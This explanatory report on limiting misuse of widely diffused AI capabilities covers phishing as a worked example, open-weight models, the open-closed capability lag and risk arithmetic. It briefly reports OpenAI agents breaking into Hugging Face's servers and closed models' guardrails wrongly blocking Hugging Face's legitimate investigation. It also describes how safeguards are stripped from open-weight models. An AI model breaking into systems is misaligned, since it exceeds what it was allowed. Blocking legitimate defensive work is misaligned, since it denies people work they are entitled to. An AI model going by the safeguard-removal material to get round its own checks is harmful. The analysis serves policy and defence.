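# Reducing the Misuse of Widely Available AI Capabilities and Limiting the Damage

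## What does it mean to reduce misuse of an AI capability that is already widely available?

Reducing the misuse of widely available AI is a part of AI governance and security policy. It starts from the assumption that many people, some of whom mean harm, already have the capability in question. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. A capability spreads, a process usually called diffusion, when its developer sells public access or publishes the model, when someone copies or steals it, or when other developers rebuild it at a lower price. Policy for the most advanced AI has mostly tried to act earlier, on what companies build and whom they let use it. The measures in this field apply to the places where a capability has effects once it has spread, such as mail systems, banks, laboratories, hospitals and courts.

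### One phishing email, step by step

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces AI misuse through a causal chain of five steps, using the example of a criminal who wants secret documents from an arms manufacturer. The criminal uses spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to particular people to get passwords or other sensitive data from them. In the first step, development, a company trains a general-purpose language model that can write such messages. In the second, diffusion, the model reaches users, including the criminal. In the third, use, the criminal has the model write emails tailored to individual employees and sends them. The fourth, initial harm, occurs when an employee is deceived and the criminal gets into the company's systems. The fifth, impact, is whatever follows. For example, the criminal might sell the documents to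 a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and more people die.

Current models can readily carry out the use step. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which phishing emails written by a language model and sent from inside the organisation worked as well as emails by communications professionals. If the two are equally persuasive, the criminal gains mostly by spending less and sending more. Reuters reporters used popular chatbots to write scam emails and to help plan a simulated campaign against older people, in an investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025). Nine of the emails went to 108 senior volunteers, and about 11% clicked, according to International Finance. A click rate alone is little help in measuring uplift, the increase in a person's chance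 of success compared with using other tools.

Policymakers can intervene just before any of the five steps.

| Step | Kind of measure that acts just before it | Example in the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Capability-modifying | The developer trains the model to refuse requests for deceptive emails |
| Diffusion | Capability-modifying | The developer keeps the model on its own servers and closes the accounts of customers who break its terms |
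| Use | Avoidance | Companies make the names and contact details of their staff harder to collect |
| Initial harm | Defence | A second employee has to approve access to the most sensitive files |
| Impact | Remedy | The company keeps some false documents among the real ones, which lowers the value of a stolen set |

The last three rows show the three kinds of adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to help with brainstorming and make no claim about how well they work.

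Expected harm is roughly N × p × D, where N is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and D the average damage per success. Avoidance lowers N, defence lowers p and remedy lowers D. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 messages go out, one in a thousand succeeds and each success costs 50,000 dollars. The expected loss is 500,000 dollars, and halving all three factors reduces it to 62,500. But the factors are not independent. If a better mail filter halves p and the criminal responds by doubling N at almost no cost, the expected loss stays the same. Cheap text generation makes it easier to send more messages, which is one reason to work on more than one factor.

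The boundaries between the steps depend on which harm the analyst picks. Bernardi and colleagues define an initial harm as, roughly, an event that *by default* leaves someone worse off or violates one of their rights. The qualifier "by default" allows for a remedy that prevents the loss. They advise choosing one harm first and working out the other steps from there. The approval rule in the table is a defence if the harm is unauthorised access, but a remedy if the harm is the theft of a password.

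### Holding capability and diffusion fixed

The paper defines adaptation as adjusting other aspects of society to reduce the expected negative impacts of AI, "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". Without that condition, the term would cover nearly everything in AI policy. A measure counts as adaptation if it would still reduce harm with every copy of the model left as it is and where it is. Staff training meets this test. A better refusal mechanism does not, because it changes the model, and neither does a ban on certain customers, because it changes who has access.

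*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, makes society's capacity to absorb harm part of the decision to release a model. The same model can therefore be acceptable to release into a well-prepared society but not into a badly prepared one. Better defences may thus lead to wider release, which would give up some of the safety gain in exchange for more access. That may be a good trade, but anyone who counts only the direct effect of the defences will overstate how much they improve safety.

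Bernardi and colleagues take the distinction between mitigation and adaptation from climate policy. Mitigation means tackling the risk at its source by cutting net carbon dioxide emissions. Adaptation means adjusting society to the climate change that happens anyway, with flood defences or different crops. They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of them, adds the example of cars. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles, then began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. Cars themselves changed, with airbags and crumple zones, and so did the society around them, with speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving.

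The climate comparison has limits. The paper acknowledges that AI's role in causing a harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable than that of emissions. Deliberate misuse also weakens the comparison, because a criminal can respond to a defense by choosing a new target, unlike floodwater.

Bernardi and colleagues use a related word, resilience, for a society's capacity to adapt through a repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it more broadly, for the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The report finds little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work in an AI context.

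### Open weights and why nobody can take them back

Open-weight models are the clearest case of AI capabilities that have already spread in a way policy has to accept. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. A closed model runs on machines that its developer controls, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (an API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change them. "Open source" usually means that the training code and data are public too, and most developers of open-weight models keep those private.

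Some safeguards are separate from the model itself, such as filtering requests and answers, monitoring use, and banning users. These only work while the developer controls access to the model, so they are lost when people run it on their own computers. Other safeguards are part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, but someone who has a copy of them can change them again to remove the refusals. Being able to change the weights also lets people adapt a model to medical notes or a minority language. Researchers are trying to make models that resist harmful changes while remaining useful, but they have no robust solution yet.

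*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that safeguards on recent open models hardly impeded AISI's testers. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scored more than 130 models on how consistently they refuse requests that a terrorist might make. One small Meta model scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 in a version without its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, hosted over 29,000 entries that advertised models as uncensored or free of safeguards. These numbers show that people routinely remove safeguards from models. They are much weaker evidence of harm, because the benchmark measures whether a model answers a request, regardless of whether anyone could act on the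 answer. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists use such models.

Most people don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a capable team can do it once and repost the result for everyone else. They add that the largest open models need substantial computing power to run and modify, so for now the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

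A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but a motivated user will find a copy elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix after release. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version, which users may choose not to install. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the wide spread of open-weight models inevitable and resilience to their risks critical.

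Developers can still somewhat reduce misuse by modifying a model's capabilities before release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed cyber-related material from the training of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the precautions, according to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Users cannot simply restore knowledge that a model never learned, but they can supply some of the missing information later, and 81% is still a high score.

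### Three reasons why restriction needs a complement

The paper's first reason is that restriction becomes less feasible with time. By one estimate the paper cites, training a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a rule aimed only at the best current models covers a handful of firms and may stay workable. But the phishing criminal doesn't need one of those models, because a convincing email takes a fixed level of ability, and the price of that level keeps falling. A rule covering every model with that ability would have to reach ever smaller actors and perhaps, one day, private individuals, which Bernardi and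 colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

Safeguards also fail in ways other than open release. Some developers leave them out on purpose, as the French company Mistral did with some of its weights so that users could test and refine their own. Users also write prompts that get closed models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Meta's Llama leaked onto the internet a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request. Outright theft is so far a weaker argument, because Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

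The paper's last reason is that blunt limits block good uses along with bad ones. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology, a would-be bioterrorist loses a possible source of help, but so do students and the scientists who fight disease. The same problem arose in cybersecurity in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their guardrails wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then switched to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

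Adaptation can be more selective, because a bank or a mail provider knows things about the context that a model developer doesn't. But it can also hinder legitimate activity. A company that hides its staff's contact details hides them from customers too, and the approval rule slows down honest employees every day. Whether adaptation is more selective has to be judged measure by measure. The argument rests mostly on the first two reasons, which don't depend on the answer.

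### Two borderline cases

Staged release means giving a model to a small group first and widening access gradually. Bernardi and colleagues list it as a diffusion intervention, but later recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. Under their definition, staging is restriction because it changes who has the model on a given day. It only postpones the harm unless others use the interval to adapt, for example by repairing software or warning staff.

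Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in stages. According to the framework that Z.AI co-wrote, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then the company offered broader access through an API, and it published the weights once its safety evaluations were complete. Every stage except publishing the weights was reversible. AISI sees similar time to prepare in the months by which open models lag behind closed ones, a delay that exists even when nobody plans it.

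The paper counts punishment as avoidance, even though a court sentences the phisher after the documents have been stolen. The sentence doesn't recover the documents, but it can deter the next person before the use step of another attack. Military strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an attack harder to carry out, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with a penalty afterwards. Avoidance includes both. If the court also orders the phisher to compensate the company, the prospect of paying deters others, which is avoidance, and the money itself is a remedy.

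Deterrence requires a credible threat of being caught, which is harder to maintain when model weights are open. The developer of a closed model can sometimes trace an abusive request to an account. When someone runs a model on a private machine, the developer has no record of the requests, so investigators have to start elsewhere, such as with the mail server, the payment or the buyer of the documents.

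## How much time does restricting access buy?

Keeping a model closed limits misuse only until someone else builds or obtains the same capability and publishes the weights.

### Rising costs at the frontier, falling costs behind it

Training the best AI model costs more each year, yet reaching any given level of performance costs less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how both can be true. It adapts an argument about training data from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020).

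How much performance a developer gets for its money depends on hardware prices, which determine how much computation the money buys, and on training algorithms, which determine how much performance that computation yields. As computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance requires less money, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect). Developers with the largest budgets benefit from the performance effect too, and they have been raising their budgets. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, far more than GPT-3 in 2020. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest investors to reach most of the dangerous capabilities first and smaller investors to follow.

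The leaders' advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can improve accuracy very little. Writing scam emails may also be close to its ceiling, because a message that already convinces most of its readers can't improve much.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today. If the cost falls by a factor of g every year, it will be 100/gᵗ million dollars after t years. These figures are illustrative:

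| Time from now | Cost with efficiency gains of 3x a year | Cost with efficiency gains of 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 year | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 years | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 years | $3.7 million | $460,000 |

Someone with $1 million to spend would wait about 4.2 years in the slower case and 2.6 years in the faster one. A higher starting price adds little to the wait. If the capability cost $200 million today, the wait would grow by less than eight months in the slower case and less than five in the faster one.

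Published figures imply that the price of training a model to a given level of performance falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. Pilz and colleagues report that the price of training an image classifier to a standard accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8x a year. Mosaic claimed that the price of matching GPT-3's performance fell tenfold over two years, or 3.2x a year. According to estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, outscored the original GPT-4 of March 2023 after training with about a sixth of the computation. That is a gain of at least 2.8x a year, or about 4x if hardware prices kept halving every two years. None of these comparisons measures a dangerous capability, and the rate may have changed since, so the sixfold column is best read as a faster case to plan for.

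The waiting times also apply only if everyone has to train their own model. Once costs fall far enough for one developer to train the model and publish its weights, nobody else has to pay for training.

### The three pillars of nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They model this nonproliferation policy on the controls that countries place on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They argue that even rival powers share an interest in it, since none wants terrorists to have these capabilities.

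Their first pillar is compute security, which treats advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Governments would track the chips, monitor shipments and stop smuggling, perhaps with the help of chips that report their own location. The second, information security, protects the weights of the most advanced models from theft, including by a developer's own staff. The third is safeguards in AI services that detect and refuse malicious requests, much as DNA synthesis companies can screen orders for the sequences of known pathogens.

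Together, the pillars cover three ways of getting a capability: building it, stealing it and asking a commercial model for help. They are much weaker against a fourth way, downloading published weights. The user doesn't have to steal the model, and no service can refuse the request. Only compute security still has some effect, because the user needs chips to run the model. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that much of their programme faces problems that better engineering won't solve, including coordination between countries, the enforcement of export controls and threats from insiders.

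### Toner's reply

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner thinks the four premises of the usual case for this proposal are basically right, but that its conclusion, that only strict nonproliferation can manage the risk, is probably wrong. The premises are that AI is getting better at things like coding and scientific research; that at some point this could make hugely destructive attacks much easier; that enough people have bad intentions that some will try; and that society can't currently stop such attacks reliably, and a single one could be catastrophic.

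Her objection rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best model is at a given time. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem because an attacker needs only a model good enough for the attack, not the best one in the world. That level keeps getting cheaper to reach as the frontier advances.

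Toner asks the reader to imagine that nuclear weapons worked the same way, so that building one took less uranium, at a lower level of enrichment, every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Monitoring would become both more intrusive and less effective. With AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

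She is equally critical of people who conclude from this that nothing should be done, because the danger remains. She proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between clear warning of what attackers will soon be able to do and the point when that capability is widely available. Defenders can use the newest models during this time, but most of the measures she has in mind, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and plans for recovery, don't need AI.

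The buffer is roughly the sum of three intervals:

buffer = w + L + u

Here w is the time from clear warning to the release of the first closed model with the capability, L is the time from that release until an open-weight model matches it, and u is the further time until many people can run and use the open-weight model. Suppose u is zero and L is four months. If testers recognise the capability two months before the closed release, defenders have six months. If nobody notices it until two months after the release, w is minus two months and defenders have only two months. This can easily happen because, as Pilz and colleagues warn, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after a model is broadly available.

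Toner supports both ways of lengthening the buffer. Limited delays lengthen L, and she values the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private while open equivalents appear months or years later. Better forecasting lengthens w. She praises the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI had stated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded from this that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

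She disagrees with advocates of nonproliferation less than her title suggests. When she presses them, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which she would also welcome. Her dispute is with those who want to restrict access indefinitely, which is how she reads Hendrycks and colleagues. She also limits her argument to misuse. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might well reduce the number of groups that can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

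One possible defence of stricter controls is that leading developers can always use better models to protect everyone else. If the best closed model finds software flaws before a weaker open one does, the spread of the weaker one matters less. Toner accepts this as part of her strategy but doubts it will work everywhere. Pilz and colleagues give biology as a likely exception, because even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

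Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or operators of critical infrastructure could be too slow to change. Whether her strategy is good enough therefore depends on how long the buffer lasts (L) and how long the defensive work takes. Researchers have mostly measured L.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measures the lag between open-weight models and the best models with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This test favors open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of the resampled sets of scores. Requiring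 a strictly higher score raises the estimate to six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months, using data from January 2023 to October 2025.

In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight and closed models on cyber capabilities only. On 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

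AISI warns against extending this result to other capabilities, so the result doesn't show how long the buffer is in biology. It also doesn't show how soon open models will match the large jump in cyber capability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Other groups have used different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves across several fields. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April and published the result in May, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind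 on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days until open models reached earlier frontier scores.

| Source | Open-weight model | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
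| Mozilla, September 2026 | Trend across models | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Overall | 177 days |

Estimates of the gap range from three to eight months, partly because the tests differ. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on its short cyber tasks, while CAISI put the same model eight months behind overall. The gap also shows no clear trend over time. AISI found that it was narrowing on cyber, Epoch AI found that it had widened slightly overall, and Barry's later estimate is near the top of AISI's range.

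A model's overall lag can also be a poor guide to its lag on one dangerous capability. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only about four months behind on cyber. The British and American institutes later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not block the tasks.

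Falling costs alone can't explain such short lags. If the cost of a capability falls to a third each year, it falls by only about 30% in four months. The developers who follow so closely must therefore have large budgets or a cheaper way of catching up. A policy that relies on training being expensive would not delay them for long.

### Why the real buffer can be longer

Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more. In CAISI's evaluation, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a programming test that CAISI had not published, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares more public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the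 gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from outside hosting services that run open models badly.

Closed developers also keep some of their best models private, so the true frontier is ahead of what outsiders can test. This lead helps defenders only if they know about it. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to set up ways for the largest developers to share information about dangerous capabilities early.

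Hardware requirements add to the delay. Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips, far more than most people who download the weights own. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. People limited to their own machines are therefore further behind than the headline figure of four months.

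Renting access to a hosted model is much cheaper than paying for the hardware to run it. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the older closed models. But a company that hosts a model can monitor its customers and cut them off, so attackers who want both a top model and privacy still have to pay for the hardware.

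Finally, succeeding in a test is easier than succeeding in a real attack. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders who responded to the intrusion and no penalty for setting off alarms. An open model that matches an older closed model on these networks may still fail against a well-defended company.

### Why the real buffer can be shorter

A model's abilities can grow after its release without any change to its weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements non-model gains and divide them by source. Inference gains come from giving a model more computation while it works on a problem. With one such technique, a small open model of 4 billion parameters performed about as well as o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. Systems gains come from the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a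 code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Asset gains come from restricted resources, such as classified data, that the original developer didn't have.

Better tools can improve closed models too, so the measured lag between open and closed models may stay the same even when the buffer for a particular capability disappears. If new software lifts last year's open model to the level of skill an attacker needs, everyone who has already downloaded the model can use that capability as soon as the software is available, with no new model release to serve as a warning. Goemans and colleagues point out that the recipe for such software spreads freely once people know it. Building the software still takes expertise and computing power, and the largest gains may depend on a strong base model.

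AISI's own figures may be off in the same direction. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

Theft would remove L entirely. A thief who copies the weights of the best closed model has its capabilities immediately, even if the model hasn't been released. No such theft has been publicly confirmed, which is some reassurance, but a capable state would try to keep one secret. The thief would still need the hardware to run the model. If a state keeps the stolen weights for its own use, the capability doesn't become widely available, but the state can misuse it straight away.

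Many common crimes do not require the most advanced models. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) analysed benchmark results for over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It also estimated the computing power needed to repeat past campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes using models of under 30 billion parameters. Most would run on a single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple computer, neither of which is subject to US export controls. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the upper estimates.

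Puri measured how much computing power the campaigns need but did not test whether they would fool anyone, and he acknowledges that models this small may not yet be good enough for all of them. He also found that ordinary uses such as call transcription and spam detection need more computing power than any of the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the fraudsters would therefore also block those uses. Delaying the next frontier model does not delay crimes that a small model can already support.

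## Which parts of the risk can still be controlled?

Once the delay ends, attackers have the capability and no policy will take it away. But they still need other things, such as a vulnerable target, materials, money and time, and defenders can act on those. The formula for expected yearly harm, N × p × D, helps identify them because AI affects each factor differently.

| Factor | What AI changes | What defenders can still change | What nobody controls after diffusion |
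|---|---|---|---|
| N, attempts | Each attempt takes less time and money, so more people try and each can try more often | Access to the other things an attempt needs, and the attacker's risk of punishment | Who runs the model, and what they ask it |
| p, chance of success | Attackers plan, write and troubleshoot better | Steps that depend on physical materials or on systems the defenders own | How good the model's help is, and how much new tools improve it later |
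| D, damage per success | One attack can reach more targets or do more to each | Backups, spare capacity, medical supplies, early detection of outbreaks | How much harm the attacker wants to do |

William Haddon, an American doctor who ran the first federal road safety agency, listed the options for preventing injuries in more detail. In *On the Escape of Tigers* (1970), he treated an injury as energy reaching a body that can't absorb it, and he listed ten countermeasures in the order they act. Society can avoid creating the hazard, create less of it, prevent its release, or slow its release. It can keep people and the hazard apart in time or space, or put a barrier between them. It can soften the surfaces that people strike and strengthen whatever might be hit. Once damage occurs, society can detect it quickly and stop it from growing, then repair what remains.

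Once a model has spread, it is too late to use the earliest of these options on the model itself, but they can still be used on other things an attack needs. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse an order for a dangerous sequence.

Haddon argued that a countermeasure doesn't have to address the cause of the damage. Good packaging protects teacups in the post however roughly the postal service handles them. Similarly, a hospital with working backups can restore its records whether or not AI helped write the malicious software. He also argued that the larger the energy is relative to what the body can withstand, the earlier in the list the effective measures are. The most destructive kinds of misuse may therefore be hard to control, because diffusion removes some of the early measures and the late ones may be too weak.

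### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), by the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, distinguishes two ways to spend money on reducing a risk. Self-protection, such as a burglar alarm, lowers the probability of a loss, while self-insurance, such as a fire sprinkler, lowers its size. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation more finely, into avoidance and defence, which are both forms of self-protection, and remedy, which is self-insurance.

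Spending on preventing attacks makes spending on limiting their damage less valuable, and vice versa. Suppose a hospital has a 5% chance each year of a cyberattack that would cost it $10 million, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year. Halving the chance saves $250,000 a year. Halving the damage also saves $250,000 if the hospital does nothing else, but only $125,000 if it has already halved the chance. Reducing the damage is worth more when an attack is more likely, so if AI raises that chance and defenders can't bring it back down, they should spend more on limiting the damage.

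Two measures can reduce expected losses by the same amount even though one makes a bad year less likely, as better locks do, and the other makes it less severe, as backups do. Ehrlich and Becker showed that self-insurance, such as backups, is therefore more attractive to people who dislike risk, whereas the appeal of self-protection, such as locks, doesn't depend on risk aversion in the same way. A hospital that would have to close after losing $10 million should value its backups at more than the average amount they save.

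Their model describes a household or firm that spends money to change its own risk. It doesn't include an opponent who notices the spending and changes plans.

### The steps inside p

Most attacks need several things to go right, so p is itself a product:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each factor is the chance of completing one step, given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and an attacker has an even chance at each. These numbers are illustrative:

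| Situation | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.1% |
| AI makes two steps easier | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 10.1% |
| Defenders then make one of the other steps harder | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0% |

One strong barrier more than cancels the help from AI, without any change to the AI itself. The steps that AI doesn't help with also limit how much it can raise the attacker's overall chance of success. If AI made two steps certain, that chance would be only 12.5%. If it raised the chance of success at each of the five steps to 90%, however, the overall chance would be 59%.

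The usual advice is to defend the steps that AI does not make easier. The reason to do so is that barriers there are more likely to last. Training staff to spot clumsy emails becomes less effective as models write better. A physical security key that employees need to log in doesn't have this problem, because a better-written email doesn't give an attacker the key. The multiplication alone would not justify this choice, since p would fall even further, to 1.1%, if defenders could cut one of the AI-assisted steps from 0.9 to 0.1.

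A barrier also has to lie on every practical route to the attacker's goal. If attackers have two separate plans that each work 3% of the time, blocking one may just lead them to use the other, an example of displacement.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because the same person or group usually attempts all the steps. Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of completing each step, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average success rate at each step is still 50%, but the overall success rate is 29.5% instead of 3.1%, and almost all the successes come from the skilled half. Multiplying average success rates can therefore understate the risk by a factor of nearly ten.

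An average success rate can also make a defence look better than it is. If a new barrier stops every unskilled attacker and no skilled one, the average success rate at that step falls from 0.5 to 0.45, but the success rate across all steps stays at 29.5%. Defenders need to know how well a barrier works against the attackers who are likely to get past the other steps.

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson applied this reasoning to biological attacks in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (2020). In their model, many actors have little power (skill and resources) and a few have a lot. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step of an attack. When an attack needs many steps, a successful attacker is probably powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely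 source. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one most affects who succeeds.

AI can quickly shift the main threat from a few capable groups to many weak ones, even if it makes only some of the steps easier. Suppose, as an invented example, that one expert team completes each of five steps nine times in ten, while 1,000 novices each complete a step one time in five. The expected number of successes is 0.59 for the experts and 0.32 for all the novices together. If AI makes two of the steps certain for everyone, the experts' figure rises to 0.73 and the novices' to 8. Barriers that only stop novices would then become much more useful than they are when experts are the main threat.

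### When one success is enough

Even a very low chance of success adds up over many attempts. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if p is 0.1% | Chance if defenders halve p to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
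| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.3% |

Halving the probability that each attempt succeeds (p) halves the expected number of successes, but it reduces the chance of at least one success by a smaller fraction as the number of attempts grows. With 1,000 attempts at p = 0.1%, defenders would have to cut p about twentyfold to bring that chance below 5%. Reducing the number of attempts helps about as much as reducing p. The chance of at least one success is about 39% with either 500 attempts at 0.1% or 1,000 attempts at 0.05%.

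For most fraud, the expected number of successes is more useful than the chance of at least one. Losses happen every day and each is limited, so halving them is a real achievement even if thousands of cases remain. For an engineered pandemic, the chance of any success matters more, because a single one could be a catastrophe before anyone had a chance to improve the defences. A 39% chance of that would be intolerable, even as an improvement on 63%. Preparation for a successful attack is therefore still worth paying for where prevention is already good.

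Nobody knows the values of N and p for biological attacks. Serious attempts have been rare, so the row with ten attempts is probably closer to past experience than the row with 1,000. The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If 1,000 people follow the same wrong advice from a model, they will all fail, and a corrected model could let many of them succeed at once.

### Why N and p move together

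Attackers decide whether an attempt is worth making. For one who wants money, it is worth making if

p × G > c

where G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt, including any expected penalty. As an invented example, suppose a tailored attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of bringing in $10,000 and takes $2,000 worth of skilled work. The expected gain is only $500, so a rational criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI lowers the cost to $200, the attack becomes profitable and N rises, even though the firm's defences are no worse than before.

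If the firm halves p, the expected gain falls to $250, which is still more than the cost, so the attacks continue with half the success rate. If the firm gets p down to 1.5%, the expected gain falls to $150 and the attacks stop. A defence can therefore reduce attempts as well as successes, but only once it makes the attack unprofitable. For mass phishing, where an extra message costs almost nothing, defenders may never reach that point. Terrorists aren't after a profit, so the inequality is little help in predicting whether they will try, although they too have limited time and money.

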